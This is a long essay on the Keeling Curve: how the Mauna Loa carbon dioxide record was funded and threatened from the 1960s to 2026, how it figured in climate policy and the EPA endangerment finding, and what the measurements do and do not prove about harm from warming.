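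Much of the value of a long record comes from discoveries that nobody can plan. In 1976 Keeling's colleague Robert Bacastow reported that the rate at which carbon dioxide rose varied with El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. By 1985 the group had found that the seasonal cycle of carbon dioxide in the northern hemisphere was growing larger, and in 1996 it reported a longer growing season there. Similarly, British scientists in Antarctica began measuring ozone during the Geophysical Year and discovered the ozone hole nearly 30 years later.

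Stopping also has consequences that do not appear in a yearly budget. Nobody can go back and measure the air of a missing year. If a new team starts later with reference gases that differ from the old ones by 1 ppm, anyone who compares the two teams' readings from ten years apart will misjudge the rise by 0.1 ppm a year, which is a seventh of a rise of 0.7 ppm a year. The difference would show up if both teams measured the same air for a period, but someone would have to pay for both.

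Sundquist and Keeling conclude that the distinction between research and routine measurement is of little use for long records, because finding hidden errors takes scientists who want to understand how the Earth works. The oxygen problem supports this conclusion. Their argument applies best to calibration and analysis, and less well to changing a cylinder or filling a flask. The scientists need not work at a university. Those at an agency can also do research on their own measurements, provided their managers do not classify the work as routine.

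Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Keeling Curve Lessons* records that Keeling found it harder to keep a steady sponsor, as agencies changed their priorities, than to win favourable reviews. Even so, one reviewer who supported him in 1979 did so grudgingly, comparing carbon dioxide monitoring to motherhood and complaining that monitoring was more expensive.

### The Department of Energy and the plan to consolidate

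In the mid-1970s Keeling's work gained a new kind of sponsor in David Slade, a manager at the federal energy research agency that soon became part of the Department of Energy (DOE). Slade thought the greenhouse effect was a serious matter for the energy industries. He helped draft plans to raise national spending on greenhouse research to $20 million or $30 million a year, including about $200,000 for a global carbon dioxide monitoring network. Slade's own small budget doubled three times between 1977 and 1980, but Keeling's money still came in uncertain contributions from several agencies.

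In 1978 Congress made NOAA, rather than the DOE, responsible for a national climate programme. NOAA promptly added ten stations to its flask network. NOAA officials had grown tired of Keeling's demands for money and precision, and the NSF had decided to stop supporting his "routine" work. At the start of 1981 he seemed to have no sponsor left. The director of Scripps appealed to Edward Frieman, who ran energy research at the DOE, and Frieman agreed to pay.

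Within months, the incoming Reagan administration forced out both Slade and Frieman and planned to end the DOE's carbon dioxide monitoring. In March 1981 Representative Al Gore held a congressional hearing at which Revelle and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider testified. Press coverage embarrassed the administration, and the monitoring survived, though the rest of Slade's greenhouse programme did not. After months of negotiation, NOAA took on some of the administrative work and the DOE kept paying. In 1982 a research institute financed by the electric power industry also gave Keeling an unexpected grant. According to the American Institute of Physics, the sum at stake was barely $200,000 a year.

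The DOE made its support conditional on a "mandated convergence" with NOAA's programme. According to Sundquist and Keeling, it also required the record to yield two new discoveries a year. Morgan and Keeling instead attribute that demand to a manager at the NSF. Ralph Keeling co-wrote both accounts, and both refer to his father's autobiography. Sundquist and Keeling's earlier account is probably right, since they were working from the funding files and the Scripps account also lists the demand among the DOE's conditions. Monitoring can take far longer to produce a major discovery; the British ozone programme had been running for more than 25 years when it found the ozone hole.

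According to Scripps Institution of Oceanography, the programme faced its most serious threat in the early 1980s, when the NSF, NOAA and the DOE were working together to put all carbon dioxide measurement under NOAA's control. This coordination was dangerous for Keeling because he had survived earlier cuts by turning to a different agency.

### One programme or two

There was a good case for giving the job to NOAA. A national record should not depend on whether one professor wins his next grant, stays healthy and keeps his interest. When Keeling died in 2005, his son Ralph, who had worked alongside him, took over the measurements. Ralph told Hawaiʻi Public Radio that he couldn't bring himself "to shut it down", which implies that he could have done so. NOAA also measures greenhouse gases at more than 50 stations, compared with about a dozen for Scripps. NOAA's *Trends in CO2* lists Mauna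 Loa as one of four main observatories, with the others in Alaska, in American Samoa and at the South Pole.

Charles Keeling answered that NOAA's programme might have problems too, and that carbon dioxide was important enough to justify two parallel sets of measurements at one spot. A rough calculation supports him. If a programme has a 2% chance of losing any given year of data, it has a 64% chance of losing at least one year over 50 years. If two programmes run the same risk independently, the chance that both lose the same year at some point in that period is about 2%. A second programme can also expose errors that a single laboratory would miss.

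The calculation assumes that the programmes fail independently, but two that share a mountain or a source of money can fail together. Events since 2010 have tested both kinds of shared risk.

### The shortfall of 2013 and the eruption of 2022

Until about 2010, Ralph Keeling received some $700,000 a year for the Scripps carbon dioxide programme from the NSF and the DOE together. The NSF then stopped paying. By November 2013 he had cut staff and was running the programme on about $350,000, as Scientific American's *Uncertain Future for Iconic "Keeling Curve" CO2 Measurements* reported. His father had needed $100,000 a year in the early 1960s, or roughly $760,000 in 2013 prices. The programme was now covering 13 sites on less than half that amount.

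NOAA could do little to help. Its monitoring division had lost 12% of its budget since 2011 and had shut down measurements at ten sites. NOAA had tried to take over all the measurements thirty years earlier, but Jim Butler, the division's director, now said that it could not simply absorb the Scripps stations, because the value of having two networks lay in their scientific independence.

Private money replaced only part of the loss. Earth Networks, a monitoring company, provided a sensor at Mauna Loa to reduce Scripps's costs. The company had announced a network of 100 greenhouse-gas stations in 2011, but was running only 25 two years later because it had almost no customers for the data. Scripps appealed to the public for donations in July 2013 and publicised the appeal on Twitter that October. The appeal eventually raised about $20,000, enough to cover only three weeks of the reduced budget,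 but it kept staff on the payroll through some lean months in early 2014.

In September 2014 the philanthropists Eric and Wendy Schmidt gave the Keeling Curve project $500,000 over five years. Scientific American's *"Keeling Curve" CO2-Monitoring Project Draws a Decent Donation* reported that the grant would let the group work through a backlog of stored air samples. At $100,000 a year, it replaced less than a third of the $350,000 a year the project had lost. Ralph Keeling's separate oxygen-measurement programme received about $400,000 from NOAA, so one of the two supposedly independent programmes was now helping to pay for the other.

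Mauna Loa erupted in late November 2022, and lava cut the road and the power line to the observatory. Both programmes had to stop measuring there, so having two teams did not protect the record at the original site. The interruption was short because they could set up instruments on Maunakea, a neighbouring volcano that is also high and in the same Pacific air. They returned to Mauna Loa during 2023.

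### The budget fights of 2025 and 2026

According to Morgan and Keeling, by 2025 the Scripps programme relied on NOAA for an annual grant, the running of the observatory, the maintenance of buildings at remote sites and the collection of air samples. A large cut at NOAA would therefore disrupt both the Scripps record and NOAA's own.

The Trump administration proposed such a cut for fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. Its plan would have closed the Mauna Loa observatory and other parts of the greenhouse-gas network. Ralph Keeling pointed out that his father could turn to the NSF when the Weather Bureau ran out of money in 1963. This time the administration wanted to cut the NSF and NASA as well.

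Congress did not accept the full plan. Hawaiʻi Public Radio reported in August 2025 that lawmakers reviewing the proposal had so far left NOAA's budget largely intact. In May 2026, the journalist Andrew Revkin wrote in *Sustaining Long-Term Science in a Short-Term World* that Congress had "blunted" the administration's spending cuts.

But money that Congress approves still has to reach the people who do the work. More than half of the scientists at NOAA's Global Monitoring Laboratory in Boulder, Colorado, work for a University of Colorado institute that depends on federal grants. The government paused those grants on 27 February 2026, according to the institute's director, Waleed Abdalati, and the money for the laboratory's university staff ran out on 24 March. The university had previously covered such delays because it trusted the government to pay eventually, but Abdalati said it could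 no longer take that risk. In April, KUNC's *Half of staff at Boulder’s NOAA Global Monitoring Lab face furloughs* (2026) reported that the university had told 42 employees to expect unpaid leave from 15 May unless the money arrived.

The Boulder case weakens the argument that a long record is automatically safer with a government agency than in a professor's laboratory. NOAA had the national responsibility, but about half of its laboratory's staff could lose their pay when a grant arrived late. The case also shows that the second programme offers little protection if both depend on the same federal government.

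The administration then proposed cutting the observatory's funding again for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. *Atmospheric carbon dioxide hits record 431 ppm* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) described the proposal in May, just after the April average at Mauna Loa set a record. The decision rests with Congress, as it did the year before.

Some of these troubles have causes other than hostility to climate research. The physicist William Happer, who thinks more carbon dioxide is good for the world, told Revkin in 2017 that he would maintain and improve every such measurement system if he could. He said the difficulty is that members of Congress see scientists asking to do what they were doing 20 or 50 years ago and wonder why the work isn't finished.

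Ralph Keeling has since set up the Keeling Curve Foundation to find public and private money for many kinds of long environmental records. In *A Vital Challenge*, Revkin traces the idea to Keeling's experience of inconsistent federal support. The foundation may not solve that problem. During the 2013 funding shortfall, Keeling expected a private donor to want stable government funding in place before giving anything.

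## How the curve was used in argument, 1965 to 2026

While Keeling was looking for sponsors, other people were taking his numbers into government reports, lecture halls, a film and eventually the law.

### The 1965 report to the President

In November 1965 President Lyndon Johnson released the President's Science Advisory Committee's *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment* (1965), a report on all kinds of pollution, from sewage to pesticides. Revelle chaired the five-member group, which included Keeling, that wrote its appendix on carbon dioxide. Physics Today's *Climate science 50 years later* (2015) calls the 23-page appendix the first official warning on the subject from scientists to policy-makers.

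The group had some 15,000 measurements from Mauna Loa and the South Pole, and wrote that these showed "clearly and conclusively" that carbon dioxide had increased by 1.36% from 1958 through 1963. The average rise was 0.23% a year, or about 0.7 ppm. Burning fuel released enough carbon dioxide to raise the level by 0.45% a year, so about half of it was staying in the air.

To forecast the concentration in 2000, they added up the carbon dioxide that fuel had produced since 1860 and would produce by the end of the century. If fuel use stayed at its 1959 level, the total would equal 28% of the carbon dioxide in the air in 1950. If fuel use grew by 3.2% a year, the average of the past hundred years, the total would be 42%, and at the recent growth rate of 5% it would be close to 60%. They assumed that half would stay in the air, as it had during Keeling's five years of measurements, which gave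 an increase of 14% to 30%. For their estimates of warming, they used a single figure, 25% above the nineteenth-century level, based on a United Nations forecast of energy demand.

Extending Keeling's line would have been much less accurate. At 0.7 ppm a year, the concentration would have risen by about 26 ppm between 1963 and 2000, but it rose by about 50 ppm. The group instead took the airborne fraction from the Mauna Loa record and used it to turn a forecast of fuel use into a forecast of concentration.

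An article reposted as Bay Planning Coalition's *LBJ and Roger Revelle 1965 Special Message* (2015) calls the committee's forecast range of 14% to 30% "on-target", because carbon dioxide had increased by 15.5% by 2000. But that 15.5% appears to count from 1965, whereas the committee counted from the nineteenth century. The forecast was also close when measured from the committee's own baseline. The committee believed that the air of the early 1960s held about 7% more carbon dioxide than it had a century earlier, which puts the earlier level at about 294 ppm. Its range therefore meant 335 to 382 ppm in 2000, and its preferred figure meant about 368 ppm. The average at Mauna Loa that year was about 370 ppm. Some of this agreement was luck, since later evidence put the nineteenth-century level nearer 285 ppm.

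The group was far less confident about the climate. "Even today," they wrote, "we cannot make a useful prediction" of the size or nature of the effects. They cited one calculation that a 25% increase in carbon dioxide would cause 0.6 to 4°C of warming, depending on how much extra water vapour the warmer air held, but they thought it was probably too high. They also reported that the world had cooled by about 0.1°C between 1940 and 1960, although more than 40% of the increase from fuel had occurred in those years. They concluded that other climatic processes had at least partly masked any effect of the gas.

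They wanted more measurement and also research into offsetting any warming, for example by spreading small reflecting particles over the sea, but their conclusions did not include burning less fuel. They estimated that changing the Earth's reflectivity by 1% might cost $500 million a year.

### From data to public image

By 1978 Keeling had almost twenty years of data. In his history of the Mauna Loa measurements that year, he called the rise in carbon dioxide "unquestionable". He wrote that it was a question whether the rise was a "peril to man", though many scientists were answering yes. He listed coastal flooding and shifts in rainfall and farming zones among the possible results, and expected high concentrations to last for at least 1,000 years. But he kept what he had measured separate from what climate models implied. A year later the Charney report, a study for the National Academy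 of Sciences, gave an influential estimate of the warming.

Al Gore, the graph's most famous advocate, had taken Revelle's course at Harvard in the late 1960s. Gore recalled in *Earth in the Balance* (1992) that Revelle showed the class the first years of results from Mauna Loa. The rise over those years was only about as large as the seasonal wave, so the students needed a teacher to explain which part of the line mattered. Gore came away more alarmed than Revelle had been in 1966.

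In 2006, twenty-five years after he invited Revelle to testify in Congress, Gore presented the curve to cinema audiences in *An Inconvenient Truth*. For the film's most theatrical moment he needed a longer time axis and a projection, so he then showed a graph covering 650,000 years, based on air trapped in Antarctic ice, and rode a mechanical lift to reach the concentration projected for fifty years ahead.

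In May 2013, newspapers around the world reported that the daily average at Mauna Loa had reached 400 ppm for the first time. Nothing special happens to the climate at 400 ppm. If each doubling of the gas adds 2°C, as in the model that Keeling cited in 1978, going from 399 to 401 ppm adds about 0.014°C. But the round number gave editors an obvious day on which to report a steady rise. Despite the attention, Scripps was asking the public for donations to fund the measurements two months later.

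The seasonal peak passed 430 ppm in 2025. UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026) gives the May 2026 average as 432.0 ppm by Scripps's measurements and 432.3 ppm by NOAA's. By July, NOAA's monthly average had fallen to 429.12 ppm as northern plants took up the gas, but it was still 1.25 ppm higher than in July 2025.

The university's announcement also gives the first reading in 1958 as 313 ppm, the value before the reference gases were corrected. Subtracting it from 432 slightly overstates the rise, both because it is uncorrected and because it is from March, which comes earlier in the seasonal cycle than May, the month of the 432 ppm figure. The average for May 1958 is a closer match. It was 315.1 ppm before correction and about 317.6 ppm after it. Measured from the corrected average, the concentration has risen by 114 ppm, or 36%.

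Announcements of new records have become routine. "Another year, another record", Ralph Keeling said in Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Passes Another Milestone* (2025). When the April average set a record in 2026, Scientific American (2026) reported that many climate scientists saw it as just one more record in the wrong direction. The concentration rises by two or three parts per million in a typical year, so almost every May sets a record. This regularity makes the graph convincing, but it also makes each new measurement less newsworthy.

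The yearly rise varies. It was 3.5 ppm in the year to May 2025 and 1.8 ppm in the year to May 2026. In February 2026 Ralph Keeling said carbon dioxide was going up "faster than ever", as quoted in KPBS's *How San Diego climate research shaped a landmark greenhouse gas ruling*. That is a fair description of recent decades compared with earlier ones, but it does not hold for every year, as the May 2026 figure shows.

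### Why the image persuades

The curve appeals partly because it is simple. The graph has one line and one unit, and a viewer can see that this year's peak is higher than last year's without knowing how the data were combined or weighted. A graph of global temperature requires more trust, because scientists have to merge readings from thousands of places.

The yearly wave adds to the line's appeal. KPBS describes it as the Earth's breath, and Ralph Keeling calls the curve "the pulse of the planet". In Legal Planet's *Touched by the Keeling Curve*, a law teacher recalls starting to cry at the board while explaining the graph to a class. The teacher attributes the graph's effect to "two profound truths in one picture": the living Earth in the wave and the scale of human influence in the trend.

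The wave is also a reason to trust the instrument, because an analyzer that was merely drifting upwards would not produce a dip every northern summer, when forests are growing. This proves that the analyzer can detect changes within a year, but not that a reading of 320 ppm in 1970 meant the same as one in 1960. The Scripps reference gases drifted by 0.06 ppm a year while the wave still looked normal. Confidence in the trend therefore depends on those gases, which do not appear on the graph.

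Viewers can also compare the rise with the yearly wave. By 1963 the concentration had risen about 4 ppm, less than the 4.8 ppm it fell between May and October 1959. In 1978 Keeling described the yearly cycle as "gradually being dwarfed" by the rise. The rise is now more than twenty times as large as the 1959 fall. The Legal Planet essay says the trend is clearly visible even in the 1960 paper, which is generous, since that paper's argument relied more on the South Pole data.

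Seasonal change is a convenient comparison, but the natural change between ice ages and warm periods is more relevant. Carbon dioxide varied by about 100 ppm between them, which is close to the whole rise since 1958. Those changes took thousands of years, so the speed of the present rise is more unusual than its size, though the Mauna Loa graph alone cannot show this.

Another difficulty is that the vertical axis usually does not start at zero. On Keeling's 1978 graph it runs from 312 to 336 ppm, so the 6% rise he reported, from about 316 to 335 ppm, fills nearly four-fifths of the height. Anyone who ignored the labels and compared heights above the bottom edge would think carbon dioxide had increased almost sixfold. On an axis from 0 to 336 ppm, the same rise would fill less than 6% of the height.

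Starting the vertical axis above zero is reasonable because the graph is meant to show change, and the seasonal wave would almost vanish on an axis from zero. It can, however, mislead a careless reader about proportions. Zero is also not a useful reference point for the climate. The 1965 committee cited models indicating that the carbon dioxide already in the air kept the ground at middle latitudes about 10°C warmer than it would be with none.

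Starting the axis at 280 ppm, roughly the preindustrial level, would be a good compromise. The curve's height would then show the increase since that time, which has grown from about 38 ppm in May 1958 to 152 ppm in May 2026. The choice of axis also matters less than it did in 1978, because the rise since 1958 now fills about a quarter of the height even on an axis from 0 to 440 ppm, and is easy to see without a magnified scale.

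The time axis can change the impression just as much, even when all the graphs are accurate. The Scripps website *The Keeling Curve*, which Monroe maintains for the public, offers graphs covering anything from one week to 70 million years. The seasonal wave dominates a graph of one year. On the 800,000-year graph, the wave disappears and the recent rise looks like a vertical line. On the longest graph, today's level no longer looks high, which suits people who argue that life has flourished with much more carbon dioxide.

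### Accepting the rise and denying the danger

William Happer, the physicist whom Revkin interviewed in 2017, is one of those people. In 2025 the acting head of NASA described plans to end the agency's Earth-focused science, and Revkin again asked Happer for his view. Happer said he still favoured federal support for "honest, well calibrated measurements" of the atmosphere, the oceans and the Sun, and hoped they would continue indefinitely.

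Happer argues that additional carbon dioxide causes only a little warming and helps plants grow, so he can accept every point on the Keeling curve and still welcome the rise without contradiction. Showing that the rise is dangerous also requires estimates of how much the gas will warm the Earth and how much harm the warming will do, after allowing for any benefits, and Happer disputes those estimates.

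Scientists had made Happer's point about plants before him. Arrhenius hoped for better harvests, and the 1965 committee expected a 25% increase in carbon dioxide to raise photosynthesis significantly in places with enough water, light and nutrients. But it also noted the common belief that in the most productive regions, such as tropical rainforests, a shortage of nutrients limits growth more than a shortage of carbon dioxide. Most climate scientists think that Happer greatly underestimates the warming and the damage. They have to show this with evidence about temperature, rainfall, ice and crops, and another twenty years of carbon dioxide readings from Mauna Loa would not persuade him.

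Happer's position still shows what Keeling achieved. In the 1950s, someone who doubted that carbon dioxide was dangerous could also reasonably doubt that it was rising. Happer fears carbon dioxide as little as anyone did then, but he wants the government to keep measuring it.

### Howe's critique and the endangerment finding

In *Behind the Curve* (2014), the historian Joshua Howe argues that scientists and their environmentalist allies treated global warming primarily as a scientific problem and expected better knowledge to force governments to act. In his account, this gave the science great authority but left the political and moral case for action underdeveloped. It also gave opponents of regulation a reason to attack the science, while the concentration of carbon dioxide kept rising.

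Emissions figures support him. The 1965 committee's table puts carbon dioxide from fuel in 1962 at 11.5 billion tonnes, or about 3.1 billion tonnes of carbon. From 2010 to 2019, fuel and cement emitted an average of 9.4 billion tonnes of carbon a year, three times as much. Emissions might have grown even faster without Keeling's measurements, though nobody can test that. But an undisputed record was not enough by itself to stop emissions from growing.

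Howe's critics can reply that the record eventually helped produce regulation in the United States. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the Clean Air Act and told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to decide, on the science, whether they endanger public health or welfare. The Act covers pollution that may "reasonably be anticipated to endanger" people, so the agency can act on a risk claim before most of the harm has happened.

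The EPA proposed its answer in April 2009. It argued that the high concentrations were "the unambiguous result of human emissions" and very likely the cause of the observed warming, and that the warming would bring heat waves, floods, drought and other harms. It therefore concluded that the concentrations themselves endangered the public. The final version, *Endangerment and Cause or Contribute Findings for Greenhouse Gases*, known as the endangerment finding, followed on 7 December 2009 and covered the "current and projected concentrations" of six gases.

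Ralph Keeling told KPBS that his father's curve helped to get people thinking about climate change and, in time, to build agreement that action was needed. He has an interest in saying so, but the claim is modest and the numbers are consistent with it. In its fact sheet on the finding, the EPA (2016) stated that average carbon dioxide concentrations had increased by about 38% from pre-industrial levels to 2009, almost entirely because of human emissions. From 280 ppm, that is an increase of about 106 ppm. About 70 ppm of it came after Charles Keeling began his measurements, and scientists worked out the rest from old air trapped in ice. Other evidence was needed to show that the added carbon dioxide would cause warming and that the warming would cause harm.

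The finding became the legal basis for limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles under three successive administrations, as Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026) explains. Scientific authority did turn into policy, which answers the strongest version of Howe's argument. But this took 51 years from the first reading at Mauna Loa and required a suitable law and a Supreme Court decision as well as the science.

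On 12 February 2026 the Trump administration repealed the finding, along with all federal greenhouse-gas standards for cars and trucks. EPA's *Final Rule* (2026) estimates savings of more than $1.3 trillion and ends the requirement that manufacturers measure, report and control these emissions. The repeal took effect on 20 April.

The agency did this without disputing the rise in carbon dioxide. It argued that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to regulate vehicle emissions to address global climate change, and that Congress would have had to grant such a large power clearly. *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026) reported that the final rule made many legal arguments and did not attack the science. The agency's 2025 proposal had also questioned the scientific basis of the finding, but the EPA's summary of the final rule states that the agency "is not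 finalizing the additional bases". Perhaps its lawyers thought the scientific arguments would be harder to defend in court.

The agency also maintains that vehicle standards make no material difference to the harms identified in 2009. The Keeling curve is a poor guide to claims of this kind. Suppose a policy cut emissions by a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 0.27 billion tonnes of carbon. If 46% of that would otherwise have stayed in the air, the concentration would rise about 0.06 ppm a year more slowly. Nobody could see that difference on a graph where the yearly rise fell from 3.5 to 1.8 ppm between 2025 and 2026. Yet the cut would be about a fortieth of total human emissions, which could be a substantial part of any solution.

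Health and environmental groups sued on 18 February 2026, and a coalition including 24 states followed in March. In April, 16 groups also petitioned the agency to reconsider, calling its claims of futility unsupported. Oil companies had not been united behind the repeal. *19 years ago, the Supreme Court told EPA it could regulate climate* (Nilsen, 2026) reports that major industry groups had not fought to remove the finding, because a patchwork of state laws might replace it.

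By mid-August the appeals court in Washington had still not set a timetable for arguments on the substance of the case, a contributor complained in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), published on Watts Up With That?, a blog that favours the repeal. The case may go on to the Supreme Court, where three of the four dissenters from 2007 remain but none of the five justices in the majority does. Jody Freeman, a Harvard law professor who advised the Obama White House on climate, told Nilsen that if the court sides with the administration, only Congress could restore the agency's authority.

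## What the record proved and what it left open

The claim that burning fuel endangers people combines several smaller claims, and Keeling's measurements support only some of them. Happer can therefore accept the rise in carbon dioxide and still dispute the danger.

### Five links from fuel to harm

The argument runs as follows:

1. People burn fossil fuel, which releases carbon dioxide.
2. Part of the gas stays in the air.
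3. The concentration in the air therefore rises.
4. The higher concentration warms the Earth.
5. The warming harms people.

The Mauna Loa record measures the third link directly and, combined with industrial statistics on fuel, also measures the second. In *Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide Concentration and the Observed Airborne Fraction*, Bacastow and Keeling used those statistics to calculate that fuel produced from 1959 through 1977 contained 72.8 billion tonnes of carbon. If all of it had stayed in the air as carbon dioxide, the concentration would have risen by 34.3 ppm. At Mauna Loa it rose by 18.8 ppm, or 55% of that. China's coal figures for the years around 1960 looked too high, so Bacastow and Keeling repeated the calculation with lower ones, which changed the fraction from 0.548 to 0.550.

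These numbers also help to show that the extra carbon dioxide did not come from another source, such as the sea. Over those 19 years the air gained about 15 ppm less than fuel supplied, so the oceans, plants and soils together must have been removing carbon dioxide from the air.

Keeling and Graven describe several other measurements that suggest the added carbon dioxide came from fuel. Carbon-14 in the air had fallen by about 2% before nuclear weapons tests nearly doubled it and hid the effect for decades. Carbon-13 has been falling too, as it should if the added carbon was once in plants. The carbon dioxide concentration at Mauna Loa exceeded that at the South Pole by about 0.5 ppm in 1960 and by about 4 ppm in the 2010s, and the gap has grown almost linearly with emissions, most of which come from the northern hemisphere. Since about 1990, scientists have also measured a decline in oxygen.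 Burning fuel uses up oxygen, whereas carbon dioxide escaping from seawater would not.

The fourth link rests on the physics of radiation and temperature records. Nobody could reasonably doubt that carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation, since Keeling's analyzer worked by measuring that absorption. How much this warms the surface depends on water vapour, clouds and the heat the oceans take up, and the analyzer measured none of these. The fifth link needs other evidence, about crops, coasts, health and how well people can adapt.

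Even the second and third links are secure only for the past. In 1978 Keeling wrote that nobody could yet tell how much of the carbon dioxide from fuel would remain in the air over the coming centuries. A model that he and Bacastow had fitted to the Mauna Loa and South Pole trends allowed for as much as an eightfold increase, to more than 2,200 ppm, before the coal ran out. Scripps Institution of Oceanography later estimated that burning all the reserves would lead to around 1,500 ppm. Both projections start from the same curve, so the difference must come from other assumptions.

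### How strongly five years of readings can favour "half"

Callendar disagreed with Revelle and Suess about how much of the emitted gas stayed in the air. A small calculation shows how far good measurements could settle the question. Suppose that none, half or all of the gas stays, raising the concentration by 0, 0.6 or 1.2 ppm a year respectively. (Keeling's own figure for "all" was 1.4 ppm. Using the lower figure makes the three possibilities slightly harder to tell apart.) An observer fits a line through five yearly averages and finds a rise of 0.7 ppm a year.

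The observer can now ask how probable that result would be if half the gas stayed, and how probable if all of it did. The ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly the data favour "half". If the averages scatter around the true line in a bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation s, the standard error of the slope over five years is s/√10, by the formula used for Keeling's first years. The ratio is then

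exp{ [(0.7 − 1.2)² − (0.7 − 0.6)²] / (2s²/10) }

The expression in square brackets equals 0.24. With s = 0.2 ppm, the divisor is 0.008 and the ratio is e^30, or about ten trillion. With s = 5 ppm, the divisor is 5 and the ratio is e^0.048, or about 1.05.

| Scatter of yearly averages | "Half" against "none" | "Half" against "all" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 ppm | e⁶⁰ | e³⁰ |
| 1 ppm | 11 | 3.3 |
| 5 ppm | 1.10 | 1.05 |

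The observer multiplies this ratio by their prior odds to get the new odds. Someone who initially thought "all" was a thousand times more likely than "half" would still favor it by about 950 to 1 after seeing the imprecise data, but the precise data would outweigh that preference.

The real measurements were at least this good. Bacastow and Keeling's monthly values average 316.14 ppm for 1959, 317.03 for 1960, 317.71 for 1961, 318.57 for 1962 and 319.03 for 1963. A line fitted to these averages rises by 0.73 ppm a year, with a scatter of about 0.13 ppm around it.

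Still, nobody should be ten trillion to one confident of anything on the basis of five numbers, because the calculation allows only for random scatter. Even a drift as small as the 0.06 ppm a year in Scripps's reference gases could mean that the true rise in the example was 0.76 ppm a year. The ratio would then fall from e³⁰ to e²¹, making the evidence about 8,000 times weaker. A drift of 0.2 ppm a year could put the true rise at 0.9 ppm a year, exactly halfway between the two hypotheses, and the ratio would be 1.

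The calculation also relies on the earlier formula's assumption that the years are independent, and it covers only three possibilities, each with a perfectly steady rise. A natural release or uptake of carbon dioxide could make one fraction look like another for a few years.

The chance of such a failure roughly limits how confident anyone should be. If a fault or a natural fluctuation had a one in a hundred chance of producing a rise near 0.7 ppm even though all the gas stayed in the air, the data cannot favour "half" over "all" by more than 100 to 1. Once scatter is this small, an observer gains far more by looking for hidden errors than by reducing the scatter further.

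Keeling's first estimate for the South Pole, about 1.3 ppm a year, is a real example of the danger. If we treat it as the difference between two yearly averages with a scatter of 0.2 ppm, the same method wrongly favours "all" over "half" by about 20 to 1. In Bacastow and Keeling's later smoothed values, the South Pole concentration rises by only 0.8 ppm a year between January 1958 and January 1963.

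### One certain link in an uncertain chain

A cautious reader in 1957 who knew that people were burning fuel might have given even odds to each of three further claims: that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would rise, that the rise would warm the Earth noticeably, and that the warming would do serious harm. Each probability assumes that the earlier claims are true, so the chance that the whole argument holds is ½ × ½ × ½, or 1/8.

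Keeling's record then makes the first of the three certain. The chance that the whole argument is right rises to 1 × ½ × ½, or 1/4. The reader has seen an excellent measurement and still puts the odds at three to one against the danger.

A reader who was already 90% sure of each of the other two claims would have moved from about 40% to 81%. Both readers double their estimate, but only the second ends up convinced. The measurement cannot make the whole argument more probable than the other two claims are together. This is one reason the record could be widely accepted without ending the dispute. In 2010, five years after Keeling's death, the New York Times' *A Scientist, His Work and a Climate Reckoning* described his discovery as "a focus not of celebration but of conflict".

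The record was more valuable than the calculation can make it look. If the concentration had stayed flat, the chance of harm by this route would have dropped to nearly zero, so the warning had passed a test that it could have failed. A one-in-four chance of serious harm may also be enough to act on, since people insure their houses against much smaller risks.

The links are also matters of degree, and the record measured how fast carbon dioxide was rising as well as whether it was. At the 1959–63 rate, the concentration would have taken about 330 years to reach 560 ppm, twice the preindustrial level. From 430 ppm, rising at 2.5 ppm a year, it would take about 50 years. The shorter time makes the question more urgent, even for someone who is still unsure about the harm.

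### What continuity adds

In a 2008 *Science* editorial marking the record's fiftieth anniversary, Ralph Keeling compared his father's measurements with surveys of the North Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm water north near the surface and cold water south at depth. He said that convincing evidence of the rise in carbon dioxide would have taken decades if scientists had measured the gas only as often as those currents (quoted in Butler 2008, *Scientists mark 50th Anniversary of the Keeling Curve*). The Scripps account similarly compares the record with field campaigns every decade or two.

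Two surveys as precise as Keeling's measurements could have shown the rise within a few years, so "decades" is probably too pessimistic an estimate of how long detection would have taken. It is a more plausible estimate of how long it would have taken to persuade doubters, because two surveys would have given them very little to check.

A straight line fits any two points exactly, so two points can't show how much the readings scatter around a trend. People would have to trust the surveyors' own estimate of the error. After fitting a line, five yearly averages leave three independent pieces of information for measuring the scatter, and nineteen leave seventeen.

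A second advantage of a continuous record is that it makes sudden errors easier to find. If there had been only two surveys, in January 1959 and January 1974, an unnoticed switch from nitrogen mixtures to air mixtures in the reference gases could have made a true rise of a little under 15 ppm look about a quarter too large, and no one could have detected the mistake from the two numbers alone. A continuous record would show a step on the date of the switch, and someone could then check what the staff had done to the equipment that week.

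The continuous record also shows how uneven the rise is. The adjusted concentration at Mauna Loa rose by 1.8 ppm during 1972 and by 0.3 ppm during 1974. Keeling and Graven explain that such swings are much too large to come from changes in fuel use. In El Niño years, much of the tropics becomes warm and dry, so plants there absorb less carbon dioxide while decay and fires release more. In a series with one measurement per decade, these swings would appear as unexplained error.

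Slow drift in the reference gases would produce a false trend, and continuous readings would only make that trend look more certain. Keeling needed the manometer to guard against this drift.

### Popper on trends and laws

A critic could accept the whole record and still object to extending the trend into the future. The philosopher of science Karl Popper made the best-known argument of this kind in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued against the belief, which he attributed to Marx among others, that history follows laws we can use to predict its course.

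The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* sets out the distinction Popper relied on between scientific laws and trends. A law is universal, meaning that a certain result follows whenever certain conditions hold. A trend describes one stretch of history, such as a population's growth between two dates. Laws support conditional predictions of the form "if X happens, Y will happen", but a trend alone supports no prediction, because it may stop or reverse when the conditions that produced it change. Astronomers can predict the date of an eclipse unconditionally only because the solar system is isolated and its motions repeat.

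Popper illustrates this with examples quoted in Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*. When a thread that can carry one pound breaks under two, a law about such threads and the facts about this one together explain why. But nobody can learn from watching a single caterpillar, however carefully, that it will become a butterfly.

Sixty years of rising readings on the Keeling curve do not, by themselves, imply a rise in the sixty-first. There is only one atmosphere, and Revelle and Suess wrote that the "geophysical experiment" under way in it could not have happened before and could not be repeated.

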